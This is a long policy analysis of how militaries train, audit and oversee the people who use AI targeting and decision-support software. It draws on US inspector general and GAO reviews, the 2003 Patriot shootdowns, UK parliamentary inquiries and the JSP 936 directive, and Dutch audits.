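In the same semiannual report, the accountants who audited NGA's financial statements made much more concrete recommendations on training. They told NGA to review its deadlines for mandatory courses, configure its systems to disable users' access in line with its policy, and check the curriculum for staff who keep track of its property. They could recommend this because NGA already had mandatory courses and a policy on access. A similar access control on Maven could lock an account until its holder had qualified.

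### Language software, strikes and secrecy

The public knows even less about the inspector general's evaluation of human language technology, which is software for tasks such as transcribing or translating speech and text. An analyst who relies on a machine translation of an intercepted call has much the same problem as the officer with the ranked list. The translation may read fluently but be wrong, and an analyst who doesn't speak the language has few ways to notice.

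According to its *Project Announcement* (2022), the DoD Office of Inspector General set out to determine how far the department's intelligence agencies had developed human language technology and integrated it into collecting, analyzing and producing intelligence. The office finished the evaluation in August 2023. The web page for *Evaluation of DoD Intelligence Agencies' Use of Human Language Technology* (2023) gives the title and date but no findings.

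Some action was still outstanding two years later. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists work from earlier reviews that was unfinished as of 30 September 2025 and normally explains what is missing. For the 2020 audit of AI data, for example, the Marine Corps had not shown that it had fixed weak passwords, monitored its networks for unusual activity and secured its data centers. For the language evaluation, the entry states only that the report is classified.

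The list shows that the under secretary for personnel and readiness, who sets training policy, is responsible for the remaining action. The recommendation might therefore concern people rather than software, but the under secretary's office has many other duties. The DoW Office of Inspector General included both the language and Maven evaluations in the follow-up review it opened in June 2026.

Some reviews of targeting with no stated connection to AI are also classified. The 2025 list includes classified evaluations of the August 2021 strike in Kabul and of targeting at US Africa Command, both with action still outstanding after three years. Inspectors therefore examine how the military selects and strikes targets, but the public may not see any findings on the people involved.

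Operational tests and inquiries into bad strikes could provide better evidence than an evaluation of how well an agency has adopted a system. In an operational test, representative users work with the system under realistic conditions while testers score the results. If the testers scored the users' decisions as well as the software's detections, the test would come close to meeting the evaluation requirement described earlier. After a bad strike, investigators can reconstruct what one officer saw and how long they had to decide.

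Central Command's preliminary assessment of the Minab strike cited inadequate supervision. This could mean that nobody had time to check the target list entry, that the procedure didn't require a check, or that the person responsible had never learned how outdated records enter the system. Only the last is a training problem, and it is unclear whether investigators have tried to distinguish among the three.

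### Drone pilots

In *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), GAO counted how many drone pilots had completed their required training, which nobody has publicly done for users of AI decision support. The report covers the Army and the Air Force, which had most of the military's drone pilots. Pilots of larger drones had a recognized job and at least four months of initial training. They then had to keep practicing in their units, and GAO could compare their records with written requirements.

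In January 2015 the Army's chief of staff ordered a review of whether poor training had contributed to drone accidents in combat. The Army's training command added up the fiscal 2014 training flight hours of units with the Shadow drone and converted them into the Army's readiness ratings.

| Shadow units | More than 440 hours (T-1, the highest rating) | 340 to 440 hours (T-2) | Fewer than 340 hours (T-3 or T-4) |
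|---|---|---|---|
| Not deployed | 1 | 3 | 61 |
| Deployed | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| At the training school | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The 61 low-rated units averaged 150 hours, less than half what they needed for the next rating. Under the Army's system, a unit rated T-3 or T-4 is untrained in at least one of its essential tasks.

GAO didn't assess whether the Army's method was valid, but it asked pilots about their experience. In all eight Army focus groups, pilots said they couldn't complete their training in their units and spent a lot of time on other tasks such as lawn care, cleaning and guard duty. One pilot had flown an average of 12 training hours a year over three years, half the required 24. In seven of the eight groups, pilots said the leaders of the larger, non-aviation units above them didn't understand their training. A targeting officer could have the same difficulty with a commander who had never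 used the software.

Senior leaders could not see the shortfall because the Army's unit status reports did not include the pilots' readiness levels. The reports also omitted the training requirement and the pilots' hours, and they combined drone units with the larger units that oversaw them. Officials at Army Forces Command, which decides which units are ready to deploy, relied on these reports. They said they had designated units as available and later learned that many of the pilots had not finished their training.

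GAO examined the fiscal 2014 records of seven Predator and Reaper units at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. A memorandum specified how many training flights pilots had to make for each of seven missions. On average, 35% of the pilots had completed the training for all seven missions. At least 91% had completed it for intelligence and surveillance, but an average of 26% had completed it for air interdiction, which involves diverting or destroying the enemy's military potential.

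Pilots could count operational flights toward the requirement, which helps explain the gap. Units were short of pilots and busy with operations, so their pilots regularly practiced only the one or two missions that commanders needed. Training took up less than 2% of the hours flown at Creech. The figures also reflect one commander's decision to excuse pilots in three of the seven units from training for four of the missions. GAO cautions that the seven units can't represent the whole Air Force.

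GAO was also concerned about the instructors. Between October 2012 and February 2015, the Army waived at least one entry requirement, such as minimum flying hours, for 73 of the 186 pilots who took its instructor course. By fiscal 2022 the share with waivers had fallen to about 4%, and GAO closed its recommendation on these waivers. This is a rare case in which a training audit led to a measurable change, and GAO could measure it because the Army had written requirements for instructors.

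The other two recommendations had mixed results. GAO had asked the Army to put pilots' readiness in the unit status reports, but closed that recommendation because Army organizations had been briefing senior leaders on drone units at a monthly video conference since 2016. In its third recommendation, GAO asked the department to cover cooperation between the services in a planned strategy for training drone pilots. An official said in 2018 that the department no longer planned a new strategy, and in July 2024 GAO was still asking what the department had done instead. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) found that the two services had not fully applied four of five principles for planning their pilot workforces.

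Flight hours are an imperfect measure of skill, because a pilot who repeats the same easy flight a hundred times may learn little. But commanders could still tell from the figures that most of the Army's Shadow units at home were not ready.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains the two modes and how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the 1970s.

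The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Its identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. As the Tornado descended, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly at them, had about one minute to decide, and fired.

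The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the report of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, describes the Patriot crew's training in unusual detail. According to the board, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but the training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board concluded that firing doctrine and training contributed to the accident.

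Training was one of many contributory factors. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they reflected weapons worldwide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The battery also had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft were using. A better-trained crew might still have fired, since it would have seen the same symbol, received no transponder reply and had the same minute to decide.

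The American inquiry reached a narrower conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that the inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defense, in accordance with procedures and the rules of engagement. The two findings are compatible because the Americans asked whether the crew had followed the rules, while the British also asked whether the rules and the training were any good. The difference matters for AI decision support because an inquiry that checks only compliance could clear an officer who had learned to trust the list too much, and leave the course unchanged.

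After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, according to Hawley. On 2 April, interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

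The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The new check put a person between the software's classification and the launch, as the human-judgment principle would require. It failed because that person did not realize what the order would do.

Accounts differ on whether the soldiers broke the rules. Investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the public summary of their inquiry gave no details. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because he believed the crews in both shootdowns had followed their training. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and took more than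 20 months to release its findings.

Other reviewers also found problems with training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing from that summer. For 12 years, the Army had trained the officers who control Patriot engagements to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

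The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, examined Patriot's performance throughout the invasion and published a summary of its classified report. The board judged Patriot's defense against missiles a substantial success and found three main shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents: unreliable electronic identification, poor sharing of information between air-defense systems, and a way of operating that didn't suit the war. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This would have made sense under a heavy missile attack, but batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in a war with 41,000 coalition flights.

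Those numbers show why teaching operators to trust the software was a poor idea. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms alongside those for the nine real missiles, so nearly half its alarms would have been false. An operator who knew only that the software was right about 99.98% of friendly flights might have trusted every alarm. A useful course would teach this arithmetic, which also applies to a model that searches a city for a few missile launchers among thousands of ordinary trucks.

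The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, which would require changes to software, displays and training. The Royal Air Force inquiry made 12 recommendations. The five in the published summary concern the Tornado's transponder, airspace planning and sharing the findings, and none calls for the US Army to retrain its crews. The inquiry asked British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did.

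In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defense school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army as a whole had trusted automation naively and had not adequately prepared crews to oversee it. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the Royal Air Force and the Defense Science Board also concluded that crews had learned to trust the system.

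### How far the comparisons hold

GAO could judge the drone pilots' training because the services had specified who needed training, how much and in what. The Patriot investigators did not depend on a training requirement in the same way, because they had wreckage, the Tornado's data recorder, witness statements and, in the British case, access to American evidence. They also knew that the software had been wrong, so they could work back from the mistake to what the crew had learned and ask whether that had made the mistake more likely.

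An audit like GAO's would probably have missed the problem with the Patriot crews. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, so an auditor who counted completed courses in February 2003 would have found nothing wrong. An auditor can count the officers who have missed a course on targeting software, but someone also has to check whether the course teaches officers to find errors or only to work faster.

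Logged hours are also a riskier measure for AI decision support than for flying. A drone pilot generally gets better with practice, but an officer who has approved thousands of correct detections may check the next one less carefully, and the log would still count that time as experience. The share of planted errors that the officer catches would be a better measure.

The Patriot comparison is weaker in other ways. The crew believed that a missile was coming at them and that waiting might kill them. An officer who sets aside an entry on a target list usually faces no such danger, so teaching that officer to trust first and check later is harder to justify. The board of inquiry could also examine Patriot's classification rules and call them too broad, whereas a model that has learned from images has no such list of criteria to examine.

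The officer would normally have more than a minute, though perhaps not always. CSIS reported a pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours at the start of the war in Iran, which averages one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once, and planners may have prepared some targets in advance, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. Investigators with access to the software's logs could find out.

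Mistakes on a target list can also be much harder to discover. When a Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft, the aircraft failed to return and its own side investigated. If an officer approves a strike on the wrong building, the people who know may be on the other side, and the military may record the strike as a success. More people also share responsibility. An analyst may validate the detection, another officer may choose the target and a commander may approve the strike, so investigators would have to examine the training of all three.

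## British parliamentary inquiries and the ministry's replies

Unlike the board of inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, two later parliamentary inquiries had no accident to investigate and relied mostly on witnesses. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee reported on AI in weapon systems. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee reported on whether Britain had the skills and companies to develop and adopt military AI.

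In November 2024, between the two reports, the Ministry of Defence issued the current version of its directive Joint Service Publication 936. It covers AI decision support as well as weapons, so it applies more clearly to the staff officer with the ranked list than the Lords' recommendations do.

The directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2024), repeats five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Two of them resemble the American principles. The responsibility principle calls for clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of human control. The understanding principle requires "relevant individuals" to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. That phrase, like the American "relevant personnel", does not specify who is included. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement",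 while US policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgment.

### What the Lords heard about trusting machines

The Lords set up their cross-party committee in January 2023. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee.

At one session of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, the member in the chair asked whether a "bias to believe" was a big concern in AI weapons. The member admitted to sometimes following a satnav despite doubts and at other times ignoring it. An officer could make either mistake with a target list. A course that taught only suspicion would therefore be inadequate, because an officer who rejects every detection gains nothing from the software and may miss a real missile launcher.

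According to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*, legal experts and software engineers told the Lords that even limited autonomy, well short of a fully autonomous weapon, creates opportunities for automation bias. Decision-support systems are exposed to this bias because their main safeguard is the person who checks the output.

The ministry's witnesses put more weight on the mistakes people make without AI. Three of them appeared on 7 September 2023: James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement; Paul Lincoln, the civil servant responsible for carrying out the ministry's AI strategy; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of UK Strategic Command. Lincoln points out that people who are "cold, wet, tired and hungry" make more mistakes, and that better analysis would help them (transcript, *Artificial intelligence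 in weapons systems*, House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, 2023). This is probably true, but a tired soldier may also be less inclined to check the analysis.

Lincoln also cited the Patriot missile system, which Ukraine was using against Russian attacks, as a useful weapon that could react faster than a person. Nobody at the hearing mentioned that a Patriot battery had shot down a British aircraft 20 years earlier, or what the inquiry had found about the crew's training.

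General Copinger-Symes gave the clearest account of a weakness that operators would need to know about. If most of the ministry's pictures of enemy tanks show them in dark green European countryside, a model trained on those pictures may miss a tank in the desert or the Arctic. He proposed filling the gaps with artificial images. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, objected that artificial images can also carry biases. The general agreed that eliminating bias completely was impossible, so some weaknesses will remain when the software reaches its users.

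### The Bishop of Coventry's question

The Bishop of Coventry, a member of the committee, asked the three witnesses what training the ministry provided for working with autonomous weapons. He wanted to know whether it covered weapons that go on learning after deployment, and the psychological pressures on the people who use them.

Cartlidge answered first, describing Phalanx, a naval gun that can engage incoming threats automatically once a commanding officer decides to switch it on. The bishop replied that Phalanx seemed relatively straightforward and asked again how the ministry met operators' training needs when AI made a system more complex.

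Lincoln said that personnel would be trained and confident in their systems, and that the ministry had to be able to certify the systems as safe and reliable. Copinger-Symes said that the forces train individuals first, then small groups with their equipment, then larger groups. He called this "normal business" but said the ministry had to keep checking whether its processes were good enough for AI. He also said that the most senior officers and officials attended sessions about every six weeks to learn about leadership in a digital age.

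None of the witnesses named a course for operators, its length, the standard they had to reach or the number who had reached it. They said that a substantial change in the behavior of a weapon that learns would send it back for legal review, but didn't say whether its operators would need new training.

Some of this vagueness was reasonable. Copinger-Symes had told the committee earlier that the ministry's target-recognition AI was mostly still in research and development, so there may have been few operators to train. But he also said that during the recent evacuation from Sudan, the forces had used commercial tools to find gatherings of civilians and safe places to move people. The committee did not learn how the people who relied on those tools' output had prepared.

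Lord Grocott later asked whether people who kill from a distance had any special training. The general talked mainly about pastoral care, teamwork and leadership, and said training was part of the answer but did not describe any.

The witnesses were more specific about the law of war. Copinger-Symes said that soldiers receive legal and ethical training from their first day, and that a junior officer must teach the lesson on the law of armed conflict in person and cannot delegate it. This training would prepare the staff officer for only part of the job, because an officer can know that attacking a school is unlawful and still not notice that the software has labeled a school as a barracks.

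### Recommendation 12 and the reply

The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, lists operator training among the factors that determine whether a person really controls a weapon. In Recommendation 12, the committee calls on the government to train anyone who has to use an autonomous weapon. The training should give them enough technical knowledge to understand how the weapon works and where its limits lie, and they should have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". It should also cover legal compliance and "the exercise of human agency".

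The recommendation goes further than the witnesses had offered, because it treats the willingness to overrule a weapon in front of a commander as something training can produce. A soldier who has learned to use the weapon and studied the law of war may still not feel able to do so.

The government replied in February 2024 in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024). It agreed with recommendation 12, with the "slight qualification" that operators don't need as much technical knowledge as a software engineer. The amount they need would depend on the system. The government also accepted that proper training is essential *before* people operate autonomous weapons or take operational command of them. Including commanders matters because the person who approves a strike may never have used the software.

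In its reply, the ministry then raises a more demanding idea from its 2022 AI strategy, which is to make "AI-enabled military operator" a distinct trade or skill set. Operators would have to qualify for a licence and recertify routinely, through processes that an auditor could check.

It is unclear how firm this commitment was. According to one paragraph, the ministry had committed to "exploring options" for the trade "and to institute" licensing and recertification "where appropriate". This could mean that the ministry had promised to introduce licences, or only to explore the idea. The weaker reading is suggested by a later paragraph, which describes the ministry as exploring options for a trade, "potentially including licensing and certification requirements". Neither paragraph gives a date or names an office that would decide.

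The replies to the other recommendations that bear on users were similarly mixed.

| What the committee wanted | What the government replied |
|---|---|
| Human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment | Agreed in substance, with the type and timing of human involvement depending on the context |
| Working definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused |
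| Standards for testing autonomous weapons, including how people interact with them | Agreed that testing must be rigorous, and promised to review its standards and update them if necessary, including for "whole human-AI teams" |
| Comparison of autonomous weapons with human-operated systems | Said that its priority was to get the best from people and machines together, with workload and training needs among the likely measures |
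| Publication of the AI ethics panel's membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes, and an annual transparency report | Promised to publish the membership, terms and past minutes shortly, and to examine options for regular reports |

The government's refusal to define autonomous weapons affects its promise on training, because it must train the users of a class of weapon without saying which systems belong to it. The committee's proposed definition of a partially autonomous weapon included systems with some autonomy in identifying and classifying targets, which might have covered the software that produces the staff officer's list. Ministers had a reasonable diplomatic concern that opponents of autonomous weapons would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban.

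*Aspiration vs reality*, the UK Parliament's online summary of the report, reproduces a scale of autonomy from the ministry's 2022 strategy. At the second level, the system assists an operator. The ranked list probably belongs there, but the scale measures how much a system does on its own, so it doesn't show whether software at that level is part of a weapon.

The reply also defines human involvement in a way that could help the officer. The ministry says it occurs where "authorised, suitably qualified and experienced people exercise judgement" to influence, direct or limit an AI system. On this reading, an untrained officer who clicks "approve" has not provided human involvement. If the ministry applied its definition strictly, it could not claim that a person controlled a targeting system until it knew that the person was qualified.

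The House of Lords (2024) debated the report on 19 April. Lord Minto, the defence minister, told peers that the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life rather than a definition or a document, as Computer Weekly reported. He rejected the committee's call for a new international agreement on autonomous weapons as "a gift to our adversaries". If human involvement is the key safeguard, the competence of the people involved matters even more.

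### Testimony and records

The September hearing took place before the ministry published its directive, so an auditor would have had little to check. The Lords could still ask about training.

Persistent questioning can also get a witness to concede a point. Baroness Doocey asked how the ministry's pay for AI specialists compared with the private sector's. Lincoln first said specialists could receive about 10% extra under a new pay framework. She told him the figure meant nothing to her unless she knew what private companies paid. After further questions, he said the ministry might pay half as much, or less. The committee put the 50% figure in its report and told the government to solve the problem.

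The bishop also asked his question twice but received no figure. Perhaps Lincoln could not have given one from memory. The witnesses promised to write to the committee about several other matters, including staff retention and legal reviews of weapons, but nobody asked them to write about operators' training. A request for the syllabus and the number of people who had completed it might have revealed more than the rest of the exchange.

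Testimony can reveal how officials think about a problem, which training records seldom show. The committee could tell from the general's answers that he saw AI training as an extension of ordinary military training and was not fully sure the old methods would be enough. An auditor who found the same courses in a database would not know whether officials had considered the alternatives.

The general's description of legal training was specific enough to check, but only records can show whether it is true of a particular unit. An auditor could look up when each officer in a targeting cell last attended the lesson and who taught it.

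### The Commons inquiry

A sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee began its own inquiry, held hearings in early 2024 and had to stop for that July's general election. The full committee took over the evidence and published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (House of Commons Defence Committee, 2025) in January 2025.

The sub-committee's terms of reference covered the ministry's priorities for AI, the strengths of British industry, how the government could develop skills and capacity in domestic companies, how those companies could join defense supply chains, and cooperation with Australia and the United States. The sub-committee did not invite evidence on how to use military AI safely, reliably and accountably, because it had decided not to duplicate the Lords' work.

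This was a sensible way to avoid repetition, but it left a gap between the two inquiries. The Lords had studied human control and the training of operators only for weapons. The Commons committee studied AI across all of defense, including planning and intelligence software, but did not invite evidence on accountable use. The staff officer's question of how a person should learn to judge the output of software that only advises fell into that gap.

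The same three ministry witnesses also gave evidence to the Commons sub-committee. They could have explained what had happened to the licence for AI operators, but this was closer to the topics on which the sub-committee had chosen not to seek evidence.

The Commons report covers skills in a chapter on the workforce, with one part on AI specialists and their careers and another on awareness of AI within the ministry. Its summary calls for AI to become a greater part of military education and for specialists to move more easily between civilian and defense jobs. More teaching about AI could help an officer who reviews targets, but it would have the same limits as the Marine Corps' general course.

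The committee mainly complained that the ministry was slow to adopt AI. It described a "say-do gap" between speeches that presented AI as transformative and a department that still treated it as a novelty. Contributors to the inquiry knew of few AI applications that had got beyond small experiments. Under the 2022 strategy, each part of the ministry was to respond within six months, but two and a half years later it was unclear which parts had done so, and only the Army had published a full AI strategy of its own.

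The report also reproduces five questions from the 2022 strategy that organizations should use to judge whether they are ready for AI. One is whether they have the culture, leadership, policies and skills "to act rapidly on AI-driven outputs". None of the five covers whether their people can tell when an output is wrong, so an organization could pass this test even if its officers approved every AI-generated target within seconds.

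Slow adoption would have given the ministry a chance to set a standard for users before many of them had the software. The committee wanted the ministry to take more risks and develop software in rapid cycles. Those are reasonable aims, given how quickly both sides in Ukraine have changed their systems, but faster updates leave less time to teach users what has changed.

### What Joint Service Publication 936 requires

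At the September 2023 hearing, the bishop had also asked how the ministry would put its ethical principles into practice and test whether it was succeeding. Lincoln answered that officials were writing a joint service publication, a policy document that applies across the armed forces and the ministry. He said the ministry could "test against" it.

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that people ought to consider and apply as far as possible. The directive covers software that recognizes objects in surveillance images and AI in decision-support tools, such as those that develop courses of action or plan logistics. It excludes common office tools if the material they produce carries little risk, though users remain responsible for checking the output. End users of any rank are among those who must apply the directive.

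Several of its provisions would affect the staff officer.

| Subject | Wording | What it would mean for the staff officer |
|---|---|---|
| Where people are involved, and who is accountable | Must | Someone has written down what the officer decides and who answers for the result |
| How much each group of people needs to understand | Must | Someone has worked out what the officer needs to know about the software |
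| The conditions in which the AI is meant to work | Must | The officer learns, for example, that the model is not meant for snow |
| Involving users in tests, including after developers retrain a model | Must | Some officers try a new version and can report its faults |
| Other sources of information when the AI gives "advice" | Should | The officer has somewhere else to look before accepting an entry on the list |
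| An analysis of training needs that considers users' trust in the system | Should | Whoever plans the course thinks about when the officer ought to distrust the software |

The passage on training gives a very good description of what users need. Users should understand how the system behaves, how well it performs and what its limits are, and learn to "calibrate their trust" under different conditions. Training should include unusual cases that strain both the users and the software and force a return to older methods. In a targeting cell, an instructor might give the software images of a snow-covered town, let its detections deteriorate, and see whether the officers notice and go back to checking images by eye.

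The passage calls this training "critical" and "essential" but never says that anyone "must" provide it, and under the directive's rule only "must" makes an action compulsory. An auditor who found a targeting team without such a course would therefore struggle to call it a breach. The ministry could have used "must" here, since it had told the Lords nine months earlier that proper training was essential before anyone operated an autonomous weapon.

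The preface sets a firmer duty. Each of the ministry's main organizations, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, has a nominated person responsible for ensuring that all staff working with AI are "suitably qualified and experienced" for their roles. This duty extends beyond the specialist posts that the directive creates, so it avoids the gap in the American workforce framework, which has no role for users. The nominated person must also consult the organization's senior officer for responsible AI about whether the training meets its needs.

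The rule is close to a qualification requirement, but the preface does not specify what an officer must know, how to test it or how long the result remains valid. It leaves those decisions to the nominated person, so one organization could require a scored exercise while another requires only the basic AI course on the ministry's learning website.

The directive also comes close to requiring evaluation. Where people and AI train together and learn from each other's behavior, someone must provide assurance of how each team behaves as a whole. The team is the right thing to measure, since a good model and a competent officer can still work badly together. But the requirement applies only to this kind of joint training, so it would probably not cover an officer who receives a list from a fixed model and never influences how it learns.

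### Who checks

Each main organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance, meaning organized evidence that a system is fit for use. Large projects and those with significant ethical risks should also have an ethics manager and an independent ethics check. Projects rated as a critical ethical risk go to the second permanent secretary (Lincoln's post in 2023) and occasionally to ministers. Organizations can approve projects with minor or moderate risks themselves.

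Each organization's executive board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance backed by "appropriate, auditable evidence". This gives the ministry a regular check that the American survey of ten components could not provide. But the boards are reporting on their own organizations and have an interest in making them look good. An outside auditor could test a statement by picking a targeting system and asking for the supporting training records.

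The ministry did not expect full compliance at once. A cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. An organization that can't meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. AI already in service need only follow the directive as far as possible. These allowances are realistic for a new policy, but an organization can easily cite them to explain why it has no course for its users.

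Money was another constraint. The ministry's AI ethics panel, a group of outside experts and officials, discussed an earlier version of the directive in May 2024. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets had to cover training and skills. The Army and the agency that buys submarines briefed the panel as two of the organizations furthest ahead in applying the policy.

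Burges Salmon, a law firm that advises suppliers, describes ministry guidance that includes a lower need for training among the effects of good design for developers to consider. A clearer screen can replace some lessons, but it can't show an officer a weakness that the designers haven't found, and a very smooth display may make a wrong detection look more convincing.

### The first annual statements

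The ministry summarized the first set of statements in October 2025. *Laying the Groundwork* (Ministry of Defence, 2025) lists 17 organizations that had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. They range from the three armed services to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The ministry says its work on responsible AI is at "a formative stage".

Over half of the organizations, at least nine of the 17, had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The figure is hard to interpret because a minority said they were not yet using AI and had less reason to train anyone. The summary also doesn't identify the eight or fewer organizations without such material. The result would be quite good if they were mostly small agencies, but much worse if they included the Army or the Royal Air Force.

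The summary doesn't give the number of people who had completed any training. A course on ethics may not teach people how to use a particular system. The summary refers readers to three pages of the government's reply to the Commons report for more detail on central guidance and training.

Every organization reported in its statement that it needed more suitably qualified and experienced people, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge. The ministry describes a shortage mainly of experts who can develop, buy and assure AI. Most organizations also said that the wider workforce needed basic competence to use AI tools responsibly. The ministry's response is a general digital skills program, with more tailored training where an organization thinks its uses require it.

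The ministry wants more responsible AI officers at working level, which could bring help closer to users. These officers would spread guidance in their units, report incidents and pass concerns upward. The ministry notes that CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends the same approach.

The ministry's summary does not take up the CSET researchers' call for an official qualification for operators of lethal systems, and it does not mention the licensed "AI-enabled military operator" that the government had described to the Lords 20 months earlier. The ministry may still have been working on the idea elsewhere. The senior officers for responsible AI would not have issued such licences because, according to the summary, they do not certify AI systems or directly oversee their use in operations.

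The summary ends with a promise that officials will "prioritise and implement" its recommendations over the following months. It does not list the recommendations, name who is responsible for them, or set deadlines, so a committee that recalled the ministry's witnesses would first have to ask what the recommendations were.

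## Auditors and legislatures in other countries

Auditors and legislators in the Netherlands, France and Canada have also examined how their governments use AI. Such reviews can easily miss people like the staff officer, because a national audit of AI may exclude military software. The main Dutch review excluded it, but a separate audit of the Dutch defense ministry covered border staff whose work resembles the officer's.

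### The Dutch survey of government AI

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 70 organizations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had abandoned. The full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), excludes AI for military, defense or national security purposes.

The auditors do not explain the exclusion. One possible reason is that they took their definition of AI and their risk categories from the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover defense. Another is that they chose the 70 organizations for their effect on citizens and businesses, and targeting software has little direct effect on either.

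The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its owner. The defense ministry's core department was among the 70 organizations, all of which replied. Under the auditors' rules, the department should have reported a tool that transcribes meetings but not one that ranks targets.

Each organization listed its own systems and gave their status, results and likely risk category under the AI Act. The auditors also interviewed 11 organizations but did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. They used a short format that, by design, contains no judgments or recommendations. The state secretary for the interior, who coordinates the government's digital policy, replied to the draft, and the auditors saw no need to add a response.

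The results were not reassuring, even for civilian software. Organizations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use (35%) met expectations. They had assessed the risks of only 132 of the 287 systems in use or being tested. Three organizations each placed AI for comparing fingerprints in a different risk category, though they may have been using it for different purposes. Organizations have an incentive to choose a low-risk category, because high-risk systems must meet strict rules.

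These figures don't show how the Dutch armed forces manage their own AI. Some organizations told the auditors that they lacked AI expertise, but the report has no finding on whether the systems' users had any training.

### Dutch border staff and their algorithm

Earlier in 2024, the same auditors had reported a test of an algorithm called API-3 in their annual audit of the defense ministry, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Ministerie van Defensie*. The Royal Marechaussee, a military police force that guards the Dutch borders, uses API-3 to help choose which flights from outside the Schengen area to check.

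At the end of boarding, airlines send the Marechaussee each passenger's name, date of birth, nationality and flight number. During the flight, the algorithm compares these details with watchlists of wanted people and with risk profiles, which are sets of characteristics rather than names. Staff verify every match by hand and, if it is correct, alert the officers at the gate and the passport desks. The gate team then checks everyone on any flight it selects, even if the alert concerned only one passenger.

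API-3 is probably not AI as the auditors defined it later that year, because it seems to apply profiles that people wrote instead of learning from data. But the person who verifies a match has much the same job as the staff officer. In both cases, software picks someone out and a human must decide whether it is right before others act.

The auditors assessed 55 risks in governance, data and modeling, privacy, and IT management. They found that the Marechaussee controlled the risks of bias and poor explainability well. IT management was much weaker, with eight of nine risks still medium or high. An outsider might have been able to change the algorithm without leaving a record of who did it. Nobody had set goals for quality or performance, so it was unclear when a risk profile counted as effective. In 2023, some profiles also missed passengers they should have flagged, and the cause was unclear.

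The auditors do not report how staff learned to verify matches or how often they got one wrong. They report nearly 5,000 alerts from watchlists and 13 from risk profiles in 2023, but not how many matches staff examined to produce them.

The 13 profile matches that staff passed are hard to interpret without the number they examined. If they examined 14, either the profiles were excellent or staff approved almost everything regardless of quality. If they examined 1,300, they rejected 99% of what the software gave them, and their skill mattered a great deal. Even then, an auditor would have to recheck a sample of accepted and rejected matches to learn whether the staff had been right.

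The auditors advised the justice minister, who is responsible for border policy, to evaluate whether the risk profiles are effective. They also told the justice and defense ministers to agree on who is responsible for processing passengers' data. A privacy assessment begun in 2018 remained unfinished partly because the ministers had no such agreement. None of this advice concerned the training of the staff who verify matches.

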